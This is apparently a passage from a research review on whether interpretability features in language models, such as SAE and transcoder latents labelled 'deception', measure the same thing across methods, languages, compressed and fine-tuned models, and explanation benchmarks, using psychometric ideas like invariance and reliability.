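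For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one, and every method performed at chance in Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. If several methods assume that a feature lies along straight directions, their shared failure to find it is weaker evidence of absence than the number of methods suggests.

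### SAEs, transcoders and the model's own neurons

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) advises researchers to switch from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders. Switching may well give a team better latents, but it doesn't establish whether tests of an SAE's "deception" latent also apply to a transcoder latent with the same name.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared an SAE and a transcoder on a small language model. Each of the model's MLPs has 8,192 neurons and allows only eight to be active at once, so its output is always a sum of eight known vectors. The researchers trained both methods on one of these MLPs, with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and found the latent closest to each true vector. The average cosine was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Evenly spread random directions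 would give at most about 0.27. The transcoder also scored higher on two other sparse designs. One likely reason is that the transcoder receives the MLP's input, which determines the active neurons, whereas with the SAE they must be inferred from the summed output.

These cosines do not show how well the SAE and the transcoder agree with each other. If the SAE latent and the transcoder latent closest to some neuron have these average cosines with it, the cosine between the two latents could be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.95. It would be 0.33 if their errors were unrelated. At that value, a common cut-off of 0.7 would reject the pair, even though each latent is the best match for the same neuron.

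Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested sameness directly by matching transcoder latents to the model's own neurons. They counted a match if a latent's encoder and decoder had cosines above 0.6 or 0.7 with the input weights and output direction, respectively, of a single MLP neuron. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the matched latents usually formed a distinct cluster. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they made up 6% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37% for the largest, but accounted for 58% and 83% of all activations.

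A neuron's activation also predicted whether its matched latent was active, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. But in one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, the latents were typically active only about a third as often as their neurons. In psychometric terms, a neuron and its matched latent seem to measure the same thing with different zero points, so an alarm that triggers whenever the unit is active would usually trigger less often on the latent.

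Matched latents were also far more likely to recur when the researchers retrained with a different seed. In a dictionary with about 32,000 latents, 94% of the matched ones had a strong counterpart in another run, compared with about 9% of the rest. Because the neurons come from the model and not from dictionary training, this is good evidence that the matched latents reflect the model, but it does not show that their labels are right. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this was common at moderate activations, although a neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as those of a transcoder latent.

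The unmatched latents may still contain something that single neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched both transcoder latents and neurons for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, close to that of the latents. The researchers then looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. The latent was responding to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none, so the two methods had found different things despite their similar AUCs.

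Which method is better depends on the measure. After the researchers fitted a small linear correction, a few dozen active neurons per token preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately.

Direct tests of sameness are harder to find for crosscoders and matrix factorisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare SAEs with both in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A researcher can directly correlate a crosscoder latent's activation with an SAE latent's, but has to choose a layer before comparing their directions. Components from principal component analysis, a form of matrix factorisation, performed about as well as SAE latents on the city tasks, but this result again ranks the methods rather than testing whether they found the same feature.

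### Methods that describe activations in words

Some recent methods produce text instead of directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a natural language autoencoder has two parts, like an SAE, but uses an English description in place of the list of latent activations. One part describes an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Researchers don't have to name the components afterwards, but they also have no "deception" direction to compare with a probe.

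A team could still add this method to its matrix by scoring each text on whether the description of its activations mentions deception, then correlating those scores with the probe's. It would need to do the same for role-play, because descriptions that mention lying whenever a text contains a pirate would agree with a badly trained probe even though neither tracks deception.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a different kind of method, which writes explanations for the latents of an existing SAE. It would not add a row to the matrix. If the SAE has merged two features into one latent, a better description of that latent will still describe the mixture.

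## Comparing texts, languages and models

A developer who has tested a "deception" latent on English chat transcripts may want to use it on code, Serbian transcripts, the compressed copy of the model that customers use, or next year's model. A psychologist would treat each of these as a new population. Two methods can agree perfectly on the English transcripts and both fail on the Serbian ones, so the developer has to compare populations as well as methods.

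### An item that works differently in two groups

Psychologists often make this comparison one questionnaire item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups tend to answer it differently even when they have the same level of the construct. *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale* analyzes answers to a 20-item questionnaire on which women scored higher than men on 16 items. This alone does not show DIF, because the women may have been more depressed. Among men and women with the same level of depression, answers differed markedly on only one item, "I had crying spells". At low levels of depression, both sexes mostly answered "rarely". At high levels, women reported more frequent crying, while even the most depressed men were most likely to answer "some or a little of the time".

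*State of the psychometric methods* reports DIF in three of 51 depression items, two of them about crying. For these items, the curves relating depression to answers were equally steep for both sexes, but men had to be more depressed than women to give the same answer. Psychologists call this constant shift uniform DIF. If the steepness also differs, they call the DIF non-uniform. A shift breaks scalar invariance, and a difference in steepness also breaks metric invariance.

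A latent can have the same faults. Suppose its activation rises by 1 for each unit of deception above a threshold of 1, and deception has a standard normal distribution in both English and Serbian texts. If the threshold is 1.5 in Serbian, the latent is active on 15.9% of English texts but only 6.7% of Serbian ones. It misses 58% of the Serbian texts that are deceptive enough to activate it in English. Now suppose the threshold is 1 in both languages, but activation rises half as fast in Serbian. The latent is then active equally often in both, but an alarm set at an activation of 1 goes off for 2.3% of English texts and 0.13% of Serbian ones. Neither fault is visible in texts with little deception, because the latent is at zero in both languages, just as the crying item looked fair among people with little depression.

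Psychologists usually identify people with the same level of a construct by their scores on the rest of the questionnaire, but researchers studying a single latent have to match the texts instead.

### Topics and kinds of question

How well two SAEs agree can depend on the text's topic. Suvorikova and colleagues took the five small SAEs from their "mom, dad, my" example and compared every pair on stories about animals and stories about families. The average transport cost, their measure of distance between dictionaries, was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for families. The difference is only 2.6%, but with 20 seeds, all 190 pairs differed more on family stories.

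A change of topic can raise the transport cost in two ways. It can change the weights, so that poorly matched latents contribute more to the reconstruction. It can also change the costs of individual pairs, because two latents that are active together in one kind of story may not be in another. To separate these effects, the researchers combined the weights from one topic with the pair costs from the other and recomputed the transport plan. Changed weights accounted for 64% of the difference. The remaining 36% came from changed pair costs and is the only part that concerns how closely individual latents correspond.

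The difference did not replicate in larger models. The confidence interval for the difference included zero in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with ten seeds each. Topic may still matter in these models. In a five-seed analysis of GPT-2, the pair costs were higher on family stories, but the weights shifted towards better-matched latents, which partly cancelled the effect. The totals also combine very different latents. In the larger models, latents with only 10% of the squared activation accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost.

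This experiment compares two dictionaries on each topic rather than one latent with its concept on both topics, so it does not test any level of the invariance ladder. But it does mean researchers should report agreement between seeds together with the text they used, as psychologists report a test's reliability together with the population they tested.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared latents with the concept of answerability, meaning whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question. They searched a Gemma 2 SAE for latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages, then fitted a cut-off for each latent and applied it unchanged to four other datasets.

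On the original questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. On other questions, the latents ranged from almost random to better than the probe. A few latents matched the probe on another set of questions about passages, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on questions about the ages of real celebrities and invented people, where a few latents did well. Rewording the instructions made little difference to either method.

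The researchers also searched each dataset separately and found a latent with more than 80% accuracy every time. But the latents that worked for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities were not the ones the first search had found. Perhaps no single latent represents answerability in general, which would be a failure of configural invariance.

But low accuracy at a fixed cut-off does not establish this. Suppose a latent averages 3 on answerable questions and 1 on unanswerable ones, with a cut-off of 2. If the averages on another dataset are 6 and 4, the latent still separates the two classes just as well, but it exceeds the cut-off on nearly every question and accuracy falls to about 50%. Only scalar invariance has failed, and a new cut-off would restore the accuracy. Reporting the AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, would distinguish this case from one in which the latent no longer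 separates the classes. The datasets may also measure different things, since knowing a celebrity's age is not the same as finding an answer in a passage.

Comparing probes by their directions can also be misleading. Probes trained on different samples of the original questions had very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

### The same sentence in two scripts

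Researchers can match texts unusually closely in Serbian, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one script into the other. This lets researchers change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) points out that the model's tokenizer produces entirely different tokens for each script, so the model still receives very different input.

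*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests public SAEs for Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. It first measures the overlap between the latents active at the ends of two sentences, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.73 for the same sentence in the two Serbian scripts. It was 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, so many latents respond to something that translation preserves.

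Karne then tested the labels of individual latents. The test used latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described content, such as "political leaders". This is how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
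| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

This is close to a test for differential item functioning (DIF), because every version of a sentence should contain the same amount of the concept. The latents fail scalar invariance in the later layers, because the same content activates them in one script but not the other. Karne recorded only whether a latent was active, so we can't tell whether the slope changed too.

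The table probably overstates the gap between English and Serbian, because Karne selected latents that were active on the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, since neither was used in the selection. A miss does not mean that the model failed to represent the concept. Karne notes that a more general latent may have been active instead, and the test covered only the last token of each sentence.

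Karne suggests latents work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. Russian makes up 6–7% of web pages and Serbian less than 0.3%, and by one estimate about 70% of written Serbian is in Latin script. But *One Language, Two Scripts* describes the two scripts as about equally common. If that is right, frequency alone would not explain why latents miss more in Cyrillic.

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE training objective that rewards similar activations for the same maths problem in six languages. In five models, this objective increased the overlap between languages at nearly every layer. The researchers then swapped the values of shared latents between languages while the model was running. The objective did not consistently make these values more interchangeable, so greater overlap did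 not guarantee that the model used the latents in the same way.

### Compressed and fine-tuned versions

Companies often compress a model before deploying it. One common method is quantisation, which rounds the weights so that each takes up 8 bits or fewer instead of 16. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through the original Gemma-2-2B and rounded versions of it, and used the same SAE to read the activations of each. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its activations in the original and the rounded model had a correlation above 0.9. The table also shows the change in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

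| Bits per weight | Latents surviving | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text better than the original, although almost a fifth of the latents no longer met the standard. A developer who checked only perplexity would see no reason to test the latents again. Most of the damage at this stage was mild, and even at 6 bits no latent had a correlation below 0.5. At 6 bits, 92% of the latents in the top quarter by peak activation still met the standard, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

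A correlation above 0.9 is good evidence of configural invariance, meaning that the latent still tracks the same thing. It doesn't establish metric or scalar invariance, because a correlation ignores differences in scale and zero point. Duan also excluded latents active on fewer than one token in 1,000, which removed more than half of the dictionary and probably most latents for rare behaviour. On the other hand, Duan used the simplest form of rounding, and more careful methods may do less damage.

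Fine-tuning a base model into a chat model is meant to change its behaviour, so researchers comparing the two models look for differences. In a crosscoder, a latent appears to exist only in the chat model if its direction for the base model has length zero. In Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the standard sparsity penalty produced 3,176 such "chat-only" latents. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* explains how this penalty can create them. The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its two directions, which causes two problems.

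The first is shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and its concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's. Omitting the base direction adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the squared error. Including it in full adds 0.15λ to the loss, or 0.06 if λ = 0.4. Training therefore shrinks the direction to zero, even though the concept is present in the base model.

The second problem, decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length one has a penalty of 2 per unit of activation. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one direction of length one, have the same total penalty, so training does not favor the shared latent.

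To detect both problems, the researchers calculated the scaling factor that made a chat-only latent's contributions best fit the base model's activations, and did the same for the chat model. If the first factor divided by the second is near 0, the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both. Most of the 3,176 latents failed a test based on such ratios.

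A BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length, largely avoided both problems. The researchers ranked its latents by how much longer each latent's chat direction was than its base direction, and took the top 3,176. They then added the contributions of either the top or the bottom half of these to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Early in an answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and the bottom half closed 6%. In a crosscoder trained with the standard penalty, the same ranking did not identify the latents that mattered.

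The researchers could not distinguish a new concept from an old one that had become active on different text, because of how a crosscoder is designed. A feature's directions in the two models can differ in length, which allows different slopes, but the feature has a single activation strength for both models, so they must have the same threshold. A crosscoder therefore assumes part of scalar invariance and cannot test that part.

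Crosscoders can also overstate what two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The crosscoder had 18,940 latents that counted as "shared" only because their directions in the two models had roughly similar lengths, which is weak evidence that they capture the same feature. Some of these latents had opposite directions in the two models, although that would not prove that the features differ if the models were trained separately, because their coordinates need not correspond.

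### Different model families

Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so researchers cannot compare their latents by taking the cosine between two directions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead paired latents whose activations correlated most strongly on the same text. They then tested whether latents close together in one model had partners close together in the other.

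One of their measures, SVCCA, finds weighted sums of each model's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, then averages the correlations. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the average was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. A less flexible measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. The random baseline matters because SVCCA can mix coordinates freely, and similar freedom to rotate factors produced false agreement in factor analysis.

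These results are good evidence that parts of the two dictionaries have a similar structure. But the researchers typically kept only about 20% of the pairs, after removing those with no shared keyword among their top tokens and those in which several latents had the same partner. Similarity between whole spaces also does not show that any named feature is shared. If one pair in a thousand matched "deception" in one model with "surprise" in the other, the overall score would hardly change. Correlations between the activations of individual pairs are more informative about a named feature, and they can differ from the overall score. For some layers, the paired latents had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

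Lan and colleagues came closer to comparing named features by comparing groups of latents with related meanings. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. In a comparison of two Gemma models, the score for 21 latents about countries did not differ significantly from that for random pairings. Even the high score for emotions does not establish that the latent for anger, for example, was paired with its counterpart in the other model.

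Training one dictionary on several models removes the need to match latents afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four small models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one numbered list of latents. A latent's activations correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of the best-matched latents in separate SAEs.

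Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards reconstructing the other models' activations from each model's own. Agreement also depends on how the active latents are selected, because selecting them jointly across the four models guarantees that the same latents are active in all of them. An earlier method, SPARC, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint selection but lower ones when latents were selected separately for each model. Separate selection is the more relevant test for a monitor that reads only one model.

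Among the shared latents, a score for how clearly a description fitted a latent correlated at about 0.9 across models, but a score for the latent's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48. Ognev and colleagues also searched for specific concepts, using eight matched pairs of texts for each of 13 families of concepts. They accepted a latent only if it responded more strongly to the concept in all four models and its strongest activations on other text confirmed the meaning. Most candidates failed, but there is evidence of configural invariance for the few that passed. Testing slopes and thresholds would require texts with different, known amounts of the concept.

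Probes can work across model families too. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, mapped the activations of four models into a common space, trained probes there and applied them unchanged to a fifth model, OLMo. Across nine properties, such as refusal and toxicity, the average AUC was 0.959 for OLMo and 0.966 for the original four. The bias probe did worse, with an AUC of 0.853 for OLMo and at least 0.956 for the others. These results support using the same probe to rank texts in a new model, but not reusing its alarm threshold. They may also not apply to other models, because Kim and colleagues screened candidates for compatibility and kept only those that scored above 90%. The rest scored below 5%.

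Safety researchers may care most about features that a new model does not share with an older one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of a crosscoder's dictionary for each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Latents reserved for one model could not help reconstruct the other's activations. They found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen's part and one for American exceptionalism in Llama's. Amplifying either latent changed the corresponding model's answers in the expected direction.

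The new design makes these latents exclusive to one model, so their position in the dictionary is not evidence that the other model lacks the feature. In tests with planted concepts, this design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives, including some concepts that both models had.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added a check that did not use the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. Effects failed to transfer more often for latents from the reserved parts than for the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder. This supports the design, although a poor linear map could also prevent a shared feature from transferring.

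They tested the shared part of the dictionary with a direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. To translate it, they picked the shared latents most similar to it in Llama and combined Qwen's versions of those latents. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. This is evidence that the two directions have the same kind of effect, but a developer would still have to measure how strong that effect is in each model.

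## Agreement between explanations and between benchmark scores

Researchers often conclude that two latents are the same because they have similar labels, without comparing their directions, activations or effects. This risks what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The opposite error, assuming that two things are different because their names differ, is called the jangle fallacy.

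The "deception" latents in Qwen and Gemma could easily lead to a jingle fallacy, because the Qwen latents concerned keeping a secret as instructed and the Gemma latents stayed inactive during most lies. The labels "secrecy in interactions" and "secrets/confidentiality" could lead to a jangle fallacy, because they may well describe the same feature. A developer who commits the jingle fallacy relies on tests of the wrong latent. A developer who commits the jangle fallacy can count one detector as two, or conclude that a model has no deception feature because no label mentions deception.

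Research that measures social concepts in text has the same problem. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers and found that only one fully checked its measure against an independent measure, while 12 did so partly. They warn that two papers on "bias" may be measuring different things. They call this the jangle fallacy, a term they trace to Truman Kelley in 1927, but using one name for two things is usually called the jingle fallacy.

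### One label on 101 latents

Even careful labels written by people can fit many latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed hand-written labels for 722 latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents.

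McCann also expresses this in bits. Picking out one latent among 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits, and the label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven latents (2^2.85 = 7.2).

Some of this overlap is harmless. The "plural nouns" latents came from 18 places in the two models, and a model may well carry the same information through several layers. Many of the labels also concern grammatical number, so the collection probably contains more similar latents than a random sample would. But ten latents labelled "she" all came from a single place in one model. The "plural nouns" label also covered latents that differed, since the annotators noted that some were active in algebra and others in scientific text. Pairing latents from two dictionaries by label alone could easily produce wrong matches.

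### How automatic explanations are written and scored

Dictionaries are far too large for people to label by hand, so most labels come from language models. One model, the explainer, reads texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four ways to score the result:

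- Simulation: the scorer predicts the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection: the scorer sorts texts into those that activate the latent and random ones that do not.
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the latent.
- Purity: the scorer rates how well ordinary texts fit the description, and the score measures whether the texts with the highest activations are the ones that fit.

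A description that is too broad can easily pass detection. Suppose a latent is active only on pirate stories and the explainer labels it "fiction". Few random web texts are fiction, so the scorer will separate the pirate stories from the random texts well, even though the latent is inactive on nearly all fiction.

McCann also points out that a detection score depends only on the description and one latent's activity, so it doesn't measure whether the description fits other latents equally well. McCann proposes a test for this. For each latent, the researcher finds others that are active on similar texts, then pairs a text that activates one latent but not the other with a text that does the reverse. The scorer has to tell from the description which text belongs to which latent. If "plural nouns" fits both latents equally well, the scorer will be right about half the time. The test requires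 roughly 32 times as many queries as a detection score, and McCann has not yet run it.

The same test would help compare two dictionaries. If two latents are true counterparts, the researcher will struggle to find texts that activate only one of them. Any such texts show where the latents differ. Lamsiyah and colleagues set a similar standard for descriptions in general. They treat selected activating examples alone as weak evidence for a label, and ask for counterexamples and comparisons with similar features before calling the evidence strong.

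### How much of a score belongs to the latent

An explanation score can change because the researcher picked a different latent, explainer or set of texts. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends reliability to several such sources of variation at once.

Suppose that lasting differences between latents account for 40% of the variation in scores. Another 10% arises because different explainers do better on different latents, and the remaining 50% comes from the random choice of example texts. With one explainer and one set of texts, the reliability is 0.40. Averaging over ten sets of texts cuts the variation from texts to 5%, which raises the reliability to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.73. With only one explainer, the reliability cannot exceed 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80, however many texts the researcher adds. The researcher can use this calculation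 to decide whether to spend money on more texts or on a second explainer.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) gives the corresponding share when only one thing varies:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much one latent's score changes when the researcher repeats the measurement. van der Ben and colleagues calculated the ICC for up to 267 latents at a time in two models, changing one part of the procedure and holding the others fixed. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

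| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

An ICC near zero means that a latent's score on one draw does not predict its score on the next. The small negative values are estimation error. Every value in the top two rows is below 0.5, which van der Ben and colleagues count as poor reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a detection score would have to be averaged over about eleven draws to reach a reliability of 0.7.

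Low values across text collections partly reflect real differences in the text, since a latent for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code. But the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, which such differences can't easily explain.

The SAE's design mattered much less than the procedure. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. A team that compares its SAE's score with one from another paper may therefore be comparing procedures rather than SAEs. The study used one scorer and one layer per model, so these percentages may differ with other scorers or layers.

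The explanations stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot, so two teams could write nearly the same description of a latent and disagree completely about how well it fits.

### Several explainers for one latent

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, GPT and Gemini models to explain all 16,384 latents of an SAE on Gemma-2-9B, much as a researcher might ask several people to code the same interview. They split each explanation into phrases and grouped phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. A group counts in full if all three explainers contribute to it, by half if two do, and not at all if only one does.

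For example, suppose one explainer writes "missing text", a second writes "omissions" and "legal citations", and a third writes "absent items" and "brackets". The phrases about absence have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and all three explainers contributed one, so the consensus score is 2/3. The score would be 1 if every phrase belonged to a group that all three shared.

Explainers can agree closely on an incorrect description because they are all given activating texts for the same latent and were probably trained on much of the same data. For latent 582, the consensus included "careful examination of records", but an expert who went back to the activating texts found several that did not fit.

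Three experts tried the paper's method of using consensus to help people inspect latents. Each expert labelled about 90 latents by hand, and a classifier used those labels to sort the rest. In all three cases, roughly half of the dictionary was classed as well explained and most of the remainder as having no coherent pattern. These totals are uncertain. On a reference set of 233 latents, which one of the researchers labelled with help from a language model, the experts' own labels had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of experts was 0.48 to 0.66.

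Thresholds on automatic scores did worse in one important respect, because they classed 58% of the latents that had no coherent pattern as well explained. Even when a latent's explanation is correct, the latent can have a fault that appears only in comparison with another latent. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another on "state". Both explanations were accurate, but the first latent was inactive on "state" for no reason to do with meaning, much as absorption makes an "L" latent inactive on "lion".

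### Benchmark scores for whole dictionaries

Researchers also compare whole SAEs by benchmark scores, often from a collection called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests whether these scores are repeatable, whether they distinguish similar SAEs and whether they track the ground truth on planted features.

To test repeatability, Chanin scored one public SAE five times with different random seeds. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. To test whether the scores distinguish similar SAEs, he trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. A benchmark passes this test if the choice of variant explains clearly more of the variation in scores than chance would.

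| Benchmark | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Distinguishes the variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting concepts from 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Automatic explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 | No |
| Removing a spurious correlation with 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | No |
| Damaging one probe but not others with 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 | No |

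Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best with each training seed. The benchmarks' rankings also agreed poorly with one another, with an average correlation of 0.44 for four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for the four similar ones. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure the same quality of SAEs.

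The explanation score repeats well here, although van der Ben and colleagues found the scores of single latents very unstable. Both results can hold because SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents. If single scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, their average would vary by only 0.004, which is what Chanin observed. An SAE's average score can therefore be reliable even if the score of its "deception" latent is unstable.

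The RAVEL score hides instability in a different way, because it averages how well an intervention changes the target fact with how well it leaves other facts alone. Across the five runs, each of these two parts had a standard deviation of almost 0.02, but their average had a standard deviation of 0.001, so they must have moved in opposite directions.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 planted features and checked whether the SAEs that recovered the features better also scored better. For concept prediction they generally did, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. Scores on the test that damages one probe were almost unrelated to recovery at the usual setting of 10 latents. On the test for removing spurious correlations, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, scores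 on both tests also got worse over the course of training SAEs on Gemma, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

### The token where researchers measure an effect

Researchers often measure how much a latent matters by switching it off at the token where it is most active and checking how the model's prediction changes. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that this convention can create disagreement between dictionaries, because each dictionary's own activations determine which token is used. In six public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, matched latents had the same most active token in only 30–48% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Even near-duplicates agreed in only about 60% of cases.

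Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, changing one setting at a time, so that each latent had a counterpart in the other five. When each SAE used its own most active tokens, disagreement between SAEs about particular latents made up 7.6% of the variance in effects. When all six used the same tokens, that share fell to about zero, and the generalizability coefficient, which estimates how well a ranking of latents would carry over to other dictionaries, rose from 0.74 to 0.87. In Gemma-3-1B, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another rule for choosing the shared tokens.

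Two SAEs agree less often on a latent's top token when the collection of text is larger, because there are more candidate tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs had the same top token for 18% of latents in the smallest collection and 10% in one sixteen times as large. The shared-token results cover only latents that were active in all six SAEs at a common token, which was 55% of those tested in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B, so they may understate the disagreement for less consistent latents.

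If two papers each report how strongly a "deception" latent affects the output, a reader can't compare the numbers without knowing which tokens the researchers used. The causal similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues define avoids this problem by comparing two latents' effects on the same inputs. The size of the change to the activation also matters. In one comparison, Noël found that a dictionary's rarest latents had smaller effects than a control group, but larger effects per unit of change.

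### Whether better explanations predict better steering

If explanations capture what a latent does in the model, SAEs with better explanations should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 90 SAEs on three models in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* The rank correlation between an SAE's average explanation score and its average steering score on AxBench was 0.30 (Kendall's tau), so if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with better explanations also steers better about 65% of the time.

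Some of this association may come from differences in sparsity. The correlation was 0.54 among the SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and slightly negative among those with 520 or 820. Averaged over groups of SAEs with similar sparsity, it was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. But measurement error lowers correlations, and Wang and colleagues tested steering with only 100 latents per SAE and ten instructions, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.30.

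They then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified, which raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.13 to 0.33. The improvement correlated at −0.07 with explanation scores. Their conclusion that interpretability does not matter for the most effective latents is too strong. The correlation uses how much each SAE gained from the selection, and an SAE that already steered well had less to gain. Both correlations also compare whole SAEs, so neither shows whether a well-explained latent steers better than a badly explained one in the same SAE.

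### What a shared label adds

Most explainers are given only the texts that activate a latent, so their labels contain little information about its direction or its effect. Chanin showed this by randomly reassigning an SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The explanation score stayed at 0.79, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Labels that describe a latent's effect on the output, such as "promotes plural verbs", are an exception.

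A label is also a very short summary of a latent's activations. Once a researcher has compared two latents' activations on the relevant texts, matching labels add almost nothing to the evidence that the latents are the same. Labels are more useful before that comparison, for finding candidates. But if labels in a dictionary of 16,384 latents carried only the 6.65 bits that McCann measured, each label would leave about 160 candidates.

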